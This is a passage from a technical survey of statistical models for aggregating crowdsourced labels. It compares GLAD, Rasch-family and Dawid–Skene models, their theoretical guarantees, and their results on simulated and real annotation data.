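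$$\theta_i^{\text{sens}} = -\theta_i^{\text{spec}} + \ln(1 + e^{\eta_i})$$

The last term is always positive, so sensitivity always exceeds one minus specificity. For example, an annotator with a specificity of 60% must have a sensitivity above 40%, the level at which their votes would carry no information. This constraint rules out swapping the labels, which would turn a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% into 20% and 10%. However, it also prevents the model from representing someone who has really mixed up the two labels. GLAD would reverse that person's votes, but this model can at best treat them as nearly worthless.

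All of these remedies assume, with varying strictness, that the crowd is more often right than wrong. GLAD's prior allows individual annotators to be adversarial, while Shah and colleagues require every annotator to have at least an even chance of being right on every item. Votes alone can't show whether this assumption holds, because the same votes could come from a crowd that is usually right or, if the true labels were reversed, from one that is usually wrong.

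### Why one item's difficulty is hard to estimate

Some parameters are identified in principle but poorly determined in practice, and item difficulty is the main example. If three annotators, each with a known ability of 1, vote on an item, they either agree or split 2–1, so only two difficulty estimates are possible. With five such annotators, there are three possible outcomes. The table gives the $\beta$ that makes each outcome most probable, first without a prior and then with GLAD's prior.

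| Votes | Best $\beta$ without a prior | Best $\beta$ with GLAD's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 2–1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 5–0 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 4–1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Without a prior, the best-fitting estimate from three votes is either that the item is infinitely easy, if the votes agree, or that every annotator is guessing at random, if they split. The moderate values in the last column come mainly from the prior. The votes are also weak evidence, since a 3–0 vote is only 3.4 times as probable on a very easy item ($\beta = 3$) as on one where these annotators are right 55% of the time ($\beta = 0.2$). When abilities differ, more estimates of $\beta$ are possible, but each is still based on only three votes.

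Labelling more items doesn't help much in estimating difficulty, because each new item adds another difficulty to estimate. Ability is easier to estimate because one annotator may label hundreds of items. Wullschleger and colleagues recovered abilities more reliably than difficulties, as this would suggest.

Shah and colleagues prove that, even when the true labels are known, no method can guarantee a mean squared error in the annotators' item-by-item accuracies below a constant divided by the average number of votes per item. The proof uses identical annotators and two kinds of items, ones they get right half the time and ones they get right slightly more often. A handful of votes per item isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for tests with an answer key. Its estimates converge on the true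 values if each person answers each item with a probability of at least about $\log r / r$, where $r$ is the number of people. Meeting this condition requires the number of answers per item to grow with $\log r$, so that number can't stay at three or five as the project expands.

Votes from people who label very few items add disproportionately little information. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) observes that someone who answers only one item contributes nothing to the estimates of difficulty. If they get it wrong, they may be weak or the item may be hard, and they have given no other answers to compare it with.

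The usual response is to pull uncertain difficulty estimates towards a common value. In *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015) penalize large parameters for both annotators and items. They suggest setting the item penalty to the annotator penalty multiplied by the ratio of votes per annotator to votes per item. If each annotator labels 200 items and each item gets four votes, the item penalty is fifty times the annotator penalty.

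For GLAD with two equally common labels, a rough estimate of difficulty does limited harm because, as shown earlier, once the abilities are fixed, difficulty changes the confidence in a label but not which label is more probable. In the Rasch family, difficulty can also change which label is more probable.

### Hard items under GLAD and Rasch

As an item gets harder, every annotator's accuracy approaches 50% in GLAD but zero in the Rasch model. In the Rasch model, a vote from annotator $i$ on item $j$ adds $\theta_i - b_j$, the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty, to the log odds of the label they chose. If the difficulty exceeds the ability, the vote makes that label less likely.

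Suppose an expert with ability 2 and two weak annotators with ability 0 label an item of difficulty 1, and the two possible labels are equally likely beforehand. The expert is right 73% of the time and each weak annotator 27%. If all three choose the same label, its log odds are $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, so its probability is only 27%. A guessing floor of 0.5 raises the accuracies to 87% and 63%, and the unanimous label then has a probability of 95%.

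| Votes | Probability of the expert's label, Rasch | With a guessing floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Both weak annotators agree with the expert | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Both weak annotators disagree with the expert | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Without the floor, the expert's label is most credible when both weak annotators reject it. The size of the floor also matters. With a floor of 0.2, the weak annotators are still right less than half the time, and the model gives the unanimous label a 65% probability.

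This example holds the difficulty at 1, but a model that also estimates $b$ would normally lower it for an item on which everyone agrees. With a standard normal prior on $b$ and the same abilities, the estimate settles at about −0.7, where the unanimous label has a 98% probability of being correct. But this correction depends on the prior or the starting point, because the votes alone fit a very easy item that everyone gets right and a very hard one that everyone gets wrong equally well. If the fit starts at $b = 1$ without a prior, the unanimous label is more likely wrong than right, so EM raises $b$. If it starts from the majority's label, EM lowers $b$. The ambiguity of the answer key therefore also arises for individual items in the Rasch model, whereas GLAD prevents this by keeping $\beta$ positive.

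The odd results make sense for questions that fool most people, such as the plural of "octopus". GLAD can't represent such questions. If the expert votes 1 and both weak annotators vote 0, the Rasch model with the same prior puts the difficulty at about 0.5 and gives the expert's label a probability of 92%. That is reasonable for a question with a popular wrong answer, but much less so for a blurred photograph, where the weak annotators are probably guessing.

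Zhou and colleagues object to GLAD for a different reason, based on Rasch's principle that a comparison of two items should not depend on who labelled them. Suppose an annotator gets exactly one of two items right. In the Rasch model, if the difficulties are 0 and 1, the probability that they got the easier one right is 73%, whatever their ability. In GLAD, with $\beta$ values of 3 and 1, it is 98% for an annotator with ability 2, 73% for one with ability 0.5 and 50% for one with ability 0.

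GLAD clearly violates the principle, but it's less clear that this is a fault. Someone who guesses on everything should do equally well on both items, so some dependence on the annotator is what one would expect in a two-way choice. The principle fits better when a hard item actively misleads people. The model that Zhou and colleagues derive from it allows for this in detail:

$$P(L_{ij} = l \mid Z_j = k) \propto \exp\big[s_i(k,l) + t_j(k,l)\big]$$

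$s_i(k,l)$ describes annotator $i$'s tendency to vote $l$ on items of class $k$, and $t_j(k,l)$ describes how strongly item $j$ leads all annotators to make that mistake. Without the item terms, this is the Dawid–Skene model. The item terms allow for items that mislead the whole crowd, such as a photograph of a cat that looks like a fox. But each item's table of terms must be estimated from its few votes, which is why the item penalty is heavy.

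A guessing floor is the simplest way to keep a weak vote from counting as evidence against the label it supports. With a floor of 0.5, the model treats no annotator as worse than chance, which also rules out the label swap. Like Han and colleagues' constraint, this floor prevents the model from detecting adversarial annotators and reversing their votes. Wullschleger and colleagues and Han and colleagues both estimate a separate floor for each item. The prior mean is 0.2 in Wullschleger and colleagues' model and 0.5 in Han and colleagues' model, and only 0.5 matches random guessing between two labels.

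### Errors that depend on the true class

GLAD can't distinguish the two dentists described earlier, one with 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity and the other with the reverse. The Dawid–Skene model can, but it doesn't account for item difficulty. Three models published in 2026 combine item difficulty with a separate ability $\theta_{ik}$ for each annotator $i$ and true class $k$.

| Model | Probability of a correct vote when the true class is $k$ | Wrong votes when there are more than two classes |
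|---|---|---|
| CC-Rasch | $\sigma(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})$ | All wrong classes equally likely |
| Han and colleagues, full model | $c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_{ik} - b_j)\big)$ | Two classes only |
| Confusion-matrix IRT | $c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_{ik} - b_j)\big)$ | Each annotator has a table of typical mistakes |

We can see what the combination adds by setting $a = 1$ and $c = 0$ and assuming that the dentists' figures apply to X-rays of difficulty 0. A positive vote from the cautious second dentist then multiplies the odds of decay by 13, and one from the first dentist multiplies them by 2.7. On a blurrier X-ray of difficulty 1, the factors fall to about 3.2 and 1.5. At difficulty 2 they are about 0.7 and 0.9, so a positive vote from either dentist is slight evidence against decay. A floor of 0.5 would prevent this, but the constraint on adversarial annotators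 doesn't, because it restricts only the annotators' abilities and not the item's difficulty.

Singer and colleagues published CC-Rasch (Class-Conditional Rasch) in July 2026. They split each ability into the crowd's average for the class and the annotator's deviation from it, and do the same for difficulty:

$$\theta_{ik} = \mu_{\theta,k} + g_{ik}, \qquad b_{jk} = \mu_{b,k} + h_{jk}$$

The deviations sum to zero within each class, so the $\mu$ terms are averages. Gaussian priors centred on zero fix the origin of the scale, which the votes don't determine. If the two classes have equal prevalence and matching priors, the priors don't distinguish an answer key from its reverse, so the starting labels determine which one the fit produces.

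Each item has one difficulty per class, although it belongs to only one class. The M-step weights the votes by the current label probabilities, so if an item is almost certainly positive, its votes barely affect the estimate of its difficulty as a negative item, which comes almost entirely from the prior. When the label is uncertain, the model has to estimate both difficulties from the same few votes.

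Han and colleagues built their model so that other models appear when an analyst switches parts of it off. There are five switches: no guessing floor, equal discrimination, equal difficulty, equal sensitivity and specificity, and identical annotators. They distinguish 18 different models that result. Some combinations leave the following familiar formulas:

| What the analyst switches off | What remains |
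|---|---|
| Guessing floor | 2PL with separate sensitivity and specificity |
| Guessing floor and discrimination | Rasch with separate sensitivity and specificity |
| Guessing floor, discrimination and difficulty | Two-class Dawid–Skene |
| Guessing floor, discrimination and class-dependent ability | Rasch |
| Guessing floor, difficulty and class-dependent ability | $\sigma(a_j\theta_i)$, which is GLAD |

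The last row shows a minimal repair of GLAD. Restoring class-dependent ability gives $\sigma(a_j\theta_{ik})$, which allows sensitivity and specificity to differ but still pulls both towards 50% on hard items, as GLAD does. Comparing results across papers needs care because the model Han and colleagues label "IRT 2PL" has, in the versions with equal sensitivity and specificity, a guessing floor and no discrimination parameter, unlike the usual 2PL.

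Their model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates both each annotator's ability and the spread of abilities in the crowd. An annotator with few votes gets an estimate close to the crowd's average, and the model can estimate whether sensitive annotators tend to be less specific. It also estimates how common the positive class is. Wullschleger and colleagues instead treat all classes as equally likely when inferring labels, which can matter if one class is rare.

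In the confusion-matrix IRT (CM-IRT) model that Wullschleger and colleagues introduced in November 2026, the class-dependent ability is $\theta_{ik} = \theta_i + \delta_{ik}$. For two classes, its formula is the same as Han and colleagues', so the two models differ only in their priors, constraints and fitting methods. With three or more classes, CM-IRT adds a matrix $E_i$ of error probabilities for each annotator. If the true class is $k$ and annotator $i$ votes wrongly, the vote is $l$ with probability $E_i(k,l)$, and each row of $E_i$ sums to one. The model can therefore represent an annotator who mistakes tiger sharks for great whites but never for hummingbirds.

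With $K$ classes, CM-IRT has $K(K-1)$ free parameters per annotator, as many as the Dawid–Skene model, plus the item parameters. Only the sum $\theta_i + \delta_{ik}$ affects the votes, so an annotator's general ability can rise while every class-specific term falls by the same amount, without changing the model's predictions. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting the average of the sum over classes as the annotator's ability. Each annotator's table of mistakes is the same for every item of a class, so unlike the model of Zhou and colleagues, CM-IRT can't represent that one particular tiger shark looks like a great white.

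### When majority vote finds a rare class

Class-dependent errors also affect when majority vote works. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, holds that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Singer and colleagues prove a version for crowds whose accuracy depends on the class. For each class $k$, let $g_k$ be the share of annotators with accuracy above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta_k$, and let $h_k$ be the share with accuracy between $U_k$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Majority vote finds the true label in the limit if, for every class,

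$$g_k(1 + 2\delta_k) + 2h_kU_k > 1$$

Dividing the condition by two shows that the crowd's guaranteed average accuracy on each class must exceed one half. Suppose that 30% of annotators spot 90% of defects and the rest spot only 20%. Their average accuracy on defects is 41%, so majority vote misses nearly every defect as the crowd grows. At these accuracies, the better annotators would have to make up about 43% of the crowd for majority vote to find the defects.

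The condition doesn't depend on how common the class is. When a class is rare, though, the failure is harder to notice, because a crowd that misses every defect is still 99% accurate overall if only 1% of items are defective. Singer and colleagues show that, when the condition holds, the share of each class among the majority's labels converges to its true share.

The theorem assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true class is fixed, so it doesn't cover items of varying difficulty. Suppose each annotator finds 90% of the obvious defects and 30% of the subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each annotator then finds 60% of defects on average, which is above half. But as more annotators are added, majority vote becomes nearly certain to find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones.

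### What theorems guarantee when difficulty varies

A recovery guarantee is a theorem that a method gets close to the truth given enough data, provided the data come from the assumed model. Most guarantees for crowdsourcing concern the Dawid–Skene model. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, wrote that practical models with item difficulty had no such analysis, and set out to provide one for a simple case. Shah and colleagues took a more general approach the same year.

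Shah and colleagues replace a formula for accuracy with four assumptions. They assume that one can rank the annotators so that a better one is at least as accurate on every item, and rank the items so that every annotator is at least as accurate on an easier one. They also assume that every accuracy is at least one half and that an annotator's accuracy doesn't depend on the true class. GLAD satisfies these assumptions if no ability is negative. The Rasch model violates them if some accuracies fall below one half, and 2PL models violate them if their curves cross, because which of two items is easier then depends on the annotator.

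They also measure errors differently, penalizing a wrong label by the average of $(2p - 1)^2$ over the annotators, where $p$ is an annotator's accuracy on that item. The penalty is 0.64 if everyone is 90% accurate on the item, but only 0.01 if everyone is 55% accurate. This keeps a method from looking bad for failing on items that nobody can label, but it may not suit an analyst who needs the hard items to be right.

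With this measure, Shah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an average loss below a constant divided by $v$, the average number of votes per item, even when given every accuracy. A least-squares method comes within a factor of about $\log^2 d$ of that limit, where $d$ is the number of items. The lower limit is the same for the Dawid–Skene model with one accuracy per annotator, so allowing for difficulty raises the lowest loss that a method can guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor. However, they know of no efficient way to compute the least-squares answer.

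Their practical alternative, OBI-WAN, randomly splits the items into two halves. It ranks the annotators by their pattern of agreement on one half, takes a majority vote among the best-ranked annotators on the other half, then repeats the process with the halves exchanged. The vote uses the number of annotators that gives a clear lead on the most items. The ranking could equally run from worst to best, so the method uses the direction that gives more weight to annotators on the positive side.

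OBI-WAN gets within a logarithmic factor of the limit when accuracy has the form

$$p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (q_i - \tfrac{1}{2})(1 - h_j)$$

where $q_i$ is the annotator's accuracy on the easiest items and $h_j$ is a difficulty between 0 and 1. This resembles GLAD, except that it multiplies ability and easiness on the probability scale instead of the log-odds scale. For the wider class of models that includes GLAD, the guaranteed loss shrinks more slowly, as $\log d/\sqrt{v}$.

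These bounds describe large datasets and are of little use with few votes. With 1,000 items and five votes on each, $\log^2 d / v$ is about 9.5. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the least-squares bound guarantees nothing here unless its unstated constant is small.

Khetan and Oh ask how many votes a project has to buy. In their model, an item looks positive to any given annotator with probability $q_j$, and the annotator reports what they see with probability $p_i$. If $q_j = 0.75$, even a perfect annotator votes positive only 75% of the time. They define the true label as whatever the majority of the whole crowd would say, and assume that annotators are reliable on average. A popular wrong answer therefore counts as correct, so a case like the octopus question cannot arise in their model.

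The number of votes needed to bring the error rate down to $\varepsilon$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\lambda\,\sigma^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is the number of items, $\sigma^2$ is the average of $(2p_i - 1)^2$ and $\lambda$ is the harmonic mean of $(2q_j - 1)^2$, which hard items pull down sharply. This applies if the project can decide where to send each new vote after seeing the earlier ones. If it has to fix all the assignments in advance, $\lambda$ gives way to the value for the hardest item. In a project where half the items are unambiguous and half have a $q_j$ of 0.75 or 0.25, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the hardest item's value is 0.25. Compared with a project whose items are all unambiguous, it needs 2.5 times as many votes if it can adapt and four times as many if it can't.

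Khetan and Oh's adaptive method buys a few votes per item, fixes the labels of items with a clear result, and then buys more votes for the rest. *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (Bachrach, Minka and colleagues, 2012) had already proposed choosing each next question to reduce the model's expected uncertainty as much as possible. Khetan and Oh add a proof that adapting can save a substantial share of the budget, but their method requires the crowd's average reliability and the rough distribution of difficulties to be known beforehand. The guarantee also requires the number of votes per item to grow with the logarithm of the number of items.

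Zhou and colleagues justify their method differently. They assume that the votes are as random as each annotator's and each item's record of confusions allows, then choose the labels that make the votes least random. They prove that this is equivalent to minimizing a standard measure of distance between two probability distributions, and that their formula follows from Rasch's principle of comparison. Neither result shows that the method finds the true labels, and Shah and colleagues remark that nobody had yet analysed its algorithms rigorously.

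Ranking the annotators is an easier goal than recovering the labels. In *HITSnDIFFs*, Chen, Mitra and colleagues (2024) present a method that is guaranteed to rank people correctly by ability in an idealized item response setting. In that setting, people can be ordered so that, for every answer, those who chose it are next to each other. The reverse order also has this property, so information beyond this pattern is needed to tell which end has the highest ability.

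## Simulations in which the truth is known by construction

To simulate a labelling project, a researcher invents true labels, abilities and difficulties, generates random votes from them, and gives the model only the votes. The researcher can then check every estimate against the value that produced the votes. This includes the difficulties, for which real projects have no equivalent of gold labels. Success shows that the algorithm works on votes generated this way, but real annotators may vote differently.

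### Recovering GLAD's own parameters

Whitehill and colleagues began by generating votes from GLAD. Between 4 and 20 simulated annotators labelled all 2,000 images, and each image was equally likely to have either label. They drew the abilities and the values of $\log\beta$ from GLAD's priors. On average, about 77% of votes in such a crowd are right. They repeated the simulation 40 times and averaged the results.

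GLAD made fewer errors than majority vote, and the difference was largest when there were few annotators. On many images it found the true label even though most annotators had chosen the other one. The estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also correlated more strongly with the true values as the number of annotators grew. Whitehill and colleagues describe this as convergence to the true values, but it is stronger evidence that GLAD ranks annotators and images well than that the estimates themselves are accurate. A correlation stays the same if every estimate is doubled, and for $\beta$ they used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the images.

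The test conditions were very favourable. Both the formula and the priors were exactly right for these votes. Every annotator also labelled all 2,000 images, which gave the model far more information about each person than most crowdsourcing projects collect.

In a second simulation, Whitehill and colleagues tested whether the result depends on where EM starts. They ran the procedure from 50 random starting points, with 2,000 images and 20 annotators. On average, 85.74% of the inferred labels were right, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.024 percentage points, or about half an image. The runs almost certainly shared one set of votes, because fresh votes for each run would have made the accuracy vary by about 0.8 points by chance.

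For that set of votes, the starting point hardly mattered. But the starting abilities all lay between 0 and 4, so no run began with any annotator modeled as adversarial, and we learn little from the test about the risk of ending up with every label swapped. The accuracy is also oddly low. With votes drawn from the same distributions as in the first simulation, 20 annotators should have been enough for about 99%. Either these votes were much harder to interpret or the fit was much worse than it could have been.

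Even a correct model needs enough votes. Wullschleger and colleagues showed this by training classifiers on votes generated from a 2PL model. Their items were points on a plane, in ten clusters of 1,000, one for each class. They set the average ability close to the average difficulty, so that about 45% of votes were wrong. They also scattered the harder points more widely, so that a classifier could partly predict an item's difficulty from its position.

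The classifiers that used an item response model beat the best competing method for learning from raw votes, but only when each item had enough votes. Wullschleger and colleagues suggest that discrimination is too hard to estimate from few votes. A project with three votes per item may therefore gain nothing from a richer model, even if that model describes its annotators perfectly.

### Does modelling difficulty help?

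The first simulation compared GLAD only with majority vote, so it couldn't separate the benefit of modelling difficulty from that of modelling ability. Whitehill and colleagues designed another simulation to separate them. Fifty simulated annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard and half easy. Every annotator labelled all the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, "good" annotators were right 95% of the time and "bad" annotators 54% of the time. Averaged over 20 repeats, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%.

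The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25:1, which can't produce these errors. Among 50 annotators, that ratio means about 48 good and 2 bad. The expected number of correct votes on a hard image is then

$$48 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.54 \approx 46.7$$

with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Majority vote fails only if the number of correct votes drops to 25 or below, which is 13 standard deviations away. The chance of this is less than one in a quadrillion, so majority vote should have made no errors at all.

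Suppose the ratio is the wrong way round, and the crowd had 2 good annotators and 48 bad ones. The expected number of correct votes on a hard image becomes

$$48 \times 0.54 + 2 \times 0.95 \approx 27.8$$

with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A tie at 25 is now only 0.8 standard deviations away. If a coin toss settles ties, majority vote gets 21% of the hard images wrong. It gets none of the easy ones wrong, so its overall error is 10.5%, close to the reported 11.2%.

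The best possible rule knows each annotator's accuracy on each kind of image and weights the votes by their log odds. On a hard image, a good annotator's vote weighs $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ and a bad annotator's weighs $\ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16$, so one good vote is worth about 18 bad ones. There are three cases:

- Both good annotators are right on 90.25% of hard images, and the bad annotators almost never outweigh them.
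- Both are wrong on 0.25% of hard images, and the rule is then almost always wrong too.
- They disagree on the remaining 9.5%. Their votes cancel out and the 48 bad annotators decide, wrongly about 29% of the time.

The error on hard images is therefore $0.0025 + 0.095 \times 0.29$, or about 3%, which is 1.5% of all images.

The same arithmetic shows how much ignoring difficulty reduces accuracy. Averaged over hard and easy images, good annotators are right 97.5% of the time and bad ones 77%. With weights based on these averages, a good annotator's vote counts only three times as much as a bad one's, so the bad annotators can outvote both good ones on a hard image. This weighting mislabels 4.1% of images.

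| Rule | Error with 48 good, 2 bad | Error with 2 good, 48 bad | Reported error of the corresponding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | almost 0 | 10.5% | 11.2% (majority vote) |
| Weights based on average accuracy | almost 0 | 4.1% | 8.4% (Dawid–Skene) |
| Best possible rule | almost 0 | 1.5% | 4.5% (GLAD) |

The two weighted rules in the table are given the accuracies, while Dawid–Skene and GLAD have to estimate them from the votes, so it makes sense that their reported errors are higher.

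The reversal is an inference from the arithmetic, and another misprint could be the cause. The match for majority vote is also slightly further off than chance would explain, since chance should move its error by only about 0.2 points over 20,000 images. The match improves if the simulation gave each annotator a 1 in 26 chance of being an expert, so that the number of experts varied between runs. The expected error of majority vote is then 10.8%, and it varies enough between runs that 11.2% would not be unusual. The best possible error rises to about 3%, because around one run in seven would have no experts.

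If the reversal is right, the test requires a method to find a couple of experts in a crowd that is nearly guessing on the hard images. GLAD can reproduce all four accuracies almost exactly, using abilities of 2.94 and 0.16 and setting $\beta$ to 1 for hard images and to a very large number for easy ones. Dawid–Skene cannot represent the difference between the two kinds of image. The test is good evidence that modelling difficulty can cut errors substantially when experts are rare and only the hard items distinguish them from other annotators. With the ratio as printed, any sensible method would have scored almost perfectly.

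### Random votes and consistent liars

Whitehill and colleagues also added artificial votes to 3,572 real votes from online workers on 160 photographs of smiles. In one test they added up to 5,000 random votes, which reduced GLAD's accuracy much less than majority vote's. In a separate test they added up to 750 adversarial votes, which tended to be the opposite of the true label. These sharply reduced majority vote's accuracy, while GLAD detected the adversarial voters and reversed their votes.

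Rough arithmetic shows why majority vote becomes less accurate. The real data have about 22 votes per photograph, and 5,000 random votes add about 31 more. The random votes cancel out on average, but on a given photograph those for one label typically outnumber those for the other by five or six. If the workers had voted 13–9 for the right label, the random votes would overturn the result about 24% of the time. Adversarial votes do more damage because they all favour the wrong label. The full 750 add fewer than five per photograph, but five would turn a correct 13–9 result into an incorrect 13–14 one.

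GLAD should give almost no weight to an annotator who votes at random, but it can use a liar's votes as evidence for the opposite label, because a liar is usually wrong. Suppose an honest annotator with ability 1 votes 1 on an image with $\beta = 1$, which gives label 1 a probability of 73%. If a liar with ability −2 then votes 0, that vote adds 2 to the log odds of label 1 and raises its probability to 95%.

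GLAD can identify a liar quickly if the labels are otherwise clear. Its prior puts ability at about 1, but at $\beta = 1$, three votes that are certainly wrong, with none right, are enough to make the estimate negative. It takes more votes when the labels are uncertain. Whitehill and colleagues don't report how many virtual annotators cast the added votes, which matters because a liar who votes only once or twice is hard to detect. The adversarial votes never exceeded about 17% of the total. If consistent liars had been the majority, GLAD would probably have inverted the honest annotators' votes instead.

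With more than two labels, knowing that a vote is wrong doesn't reveal the right answer, so an unreliable annotator is less useful. Wullschleger and colleagues randomised the votes of 0 to 50% of the annotators in Dopanim, a dataset in which 20 people labelled photographs of easily confused animals from 15 classes. Each randomised vote was a uniformly random choice among the classes, which is closer to guessing than to deliberately answering wrongly, although the paper calls these annotators adversarial. All the models coped with a few such annotators, and their advantage over majority vote grew with the number of random annotators. The item response models generally did worse than Dawid–Skene when few annotators were random and better when many were.

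Adversarial annotators can account for much of a model's apparent advantage over majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, and 1,500 items per run. With three votes per item, Dawid–Skene labelled 88.2% of items correctly and majority vote 81.2%, averaged over 60 runs. Without the adversaries, Dawid–Skene's lead fell from 7 percentage points to between 3.0 and 3.5. A project that screens its annotators well should therefore expect a smaller gain than a simulation with adversaries suggests.

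The simulation also changed the same crowd in a different way, making each annotator ten points less accurate on positive items and ten points more accurate on negative ones. Each annotator's accuracy on a balanced set stayed the same, but Dawid–Skene's lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points because Dawid–Skene estimates separate error rates for the two classes.

### When the votes don't follow GLAD's formula

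Singer and colleagues tested CC-Rasch, their class-dependent model, on a simulated crowd that violates GLAD's assumption of equal accuracy on both classes. They generated 3,000 items, about one in eight from the rare class, with an average of eight votes per item. A quarter of the annotators were accurate on both classes and a quarter on neither. The other half specialised in one class, and they gradually replaced the rare-class specialists with common-class specialists.

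As the number of rare-class specialists fell, the standard methods found fewer of the rare items, while CC-Rasch's performance declined less. With the accuracies from the earlier defect example (90% for good annotators and 20% for the rest), majority vote would start to fail on the rare class once specialists in that class made up less than about 18% of this crowd.

In this simulation, hard items lowered every annotator's accuracy by a fixed amount, whereas in CC-Rasch difficulty acts on the log odds. Because the votes did not come from CC-Rasch's own formula, the test is a little more demanding than GLAD's first simulation. However, its measure of success was recall, the share of rare items that a method labels correctly. A method can raise its recall by labeling more items as rare, and recall doesn't count the common items that it mislabels as a result.

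A model can also do worse than majority vote when its assumptions fail. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, simulated 30 annotators labelling 200 items from five classes. In the first design, each item received ten votes, and each annotator had a random table of error rates, as in the Dawid–Skene model, adjusted so that the right label was always the most likely vote. The second design let the number of votes per item vary widely. In the third, six annotators were "teachers" with their own tables, and each of the 24 "students" copied one teacher's table.

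| Simulated votes | Majority vote | GLAD | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error tables, ten votes per item | 77.5% | 77.5% | 89.0% |
| Individual error tables, uneven numbers of votes | 83.0% | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| Students share a teacher's error table | 71.0% | 64.5% | 75.5% |

Dawid–Skene's lead in the first two rows is expected because its own model generated the votes. GLAD's two-point deficit in the second row is only four of 200 items and could easily be due to chance, but its deficit in the third row is 13 items.

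In the third design, which Lefort and colleagues call "correlated mistakes", the students tended to confuse the same classes but still voted independently given the true label and their error tables. GLAD assumes that all wrong labels are equally likely, so it treats agreement among several students on a wrong label as strong evidence that they are right. It may then raise their estimated abilities and give their next shared mistake even more weight. On the same votes, a variant of Dawid–Skene that sorts annotators into ten groups, each with a common error table, got 81.5% of the labels right.

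In each of these simulations, the best method was one whose assumptions matched how the researchers had generated the votes. Lefort and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true pattern outside a simulation, so they recommend trying several models on the same data.

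## Tests on real votes with known answers

To test GLAD on people, researchers fit it to real votes without using the gold labels, then score its answers against those labels.

### Greebles and smiles

Whitehill and colleagues ran two such tests in 2009, using workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first, ten workers judged the sex of each of 100 Greebles, computer-generated creatures whose horn-like organs point up in males and down in females. The images were only 48 by 48 pixels, so the workers had to look closely. The correct answers were certain because software had drawn each Greeble as male or female.

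Whitehill and colleagues randomly drew two to eight of the ten votes on each image, repeating the draw 100 times for each number of votes. GLAD was more accurate than majority vote at every number, and its accuracy varied less between draws. The differences were statistically significant, but all the draws came from the same workers and images, so the results are good evidence that GLAD is more accurate on these Greebles and much weaker evidence about other tasks.

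Majority vote did worse with even numbers of votes. Whitehill and colleagues attributed this to ties, but ties broken by a coin toss shouldn't lower accuracy. If one of four votes is removed at random, a label that led by two or more still wins, and if the votes were tied, each label is equally likely to win. Majority vote with a coin toss for ties should therefore be as accurate, on average, with four votes as with three. The drop suggests that the tie-breaking rule did worse than a coin toss, which would have inflated GLAD's lead at even numbers. The comparisons at three, five and seven votes are fairer, and GLAD also did better in those.

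The second test used the smile photographs described earlier, without the artificial votes. The muscle around the eyes contracts in a Duchenne smile, or enjoyment smile, but not in a social smile. Twenty workers cast the 3,572 votes on the 160 photographs. One vote per worker per photograph would give only 3,200, so some workers must have labelled a photograph more than once. GLAD treats these repeats as independent evidence, although a worker who misjudged a face once will probably misjudge it again.

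GLAD's labels matched the gold labels on 125 of the 160 photographs (78.12%), while majority vote matched on 115 (71.88%). Only 58 of the smiles were Duchenne smiles, so labeling every smile "social" would have matched on 102.

Singer and colleagues included a version of these data, with about 12 votes per photograph, in their 2026 benchmark. The error rates they report imply 125 correct labels for GLAD and 115 for majority vote, the same totals as in 2009. They also imply that majority vote found 43 of the 58 Duchenne smiles and mislabeled 29 social smiles as Duchenne, while GLAD found 36 and mislabeled 12. GLAD came out 10 labels ahead because it raised 17 fewer false alarms, which outweighed the seven additional Duchenne smiles it missed.

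The two methods must therefore have disagreed on at least 24 photographs. If they disagreed on exactly 24, GLAD was right on 17 and majority vote on seven. Two equally accurate methods would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time by chance, and the evidence would be weaker if there were more disagreements. The smile result is encouraging, but 160 photographs are too few to establish whether GLAD is more accurate than majority vote.

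The gold labels are also uncertain. They came from two certified experts in the Facial Action Coding System, a standard method for describing facial movements, and Whitehill and colleagues note that even such experts find the task difficult. If the experts were wrong on a random 10% of photographs, GLAD's true accuracy would be about 85% and its lead about eight points instead of six. But if the same faces misled both the experts and the workers, the measured accuracies would be too high.

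### Six datasets with gold labels

Wullschleger and colleagues ran a broader test in November 2026, on six datasets with crowd votes and expert-confirmed labels:

- Dopanim is the set of easily confused animals from the test with randomised votes.
- MusicGenres contains short audio clips from ten genres.
- SentimentPolarity contains film reviews that are either positive or negative.
- RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment) asks whether one sentence follows from another.
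- CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N contain small photographs from the same ten everyday classes, with about 51 and three votes per image.

They scored the inferred labels with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of items given a label that really have it, and recall is the share of items with that true label that the method finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

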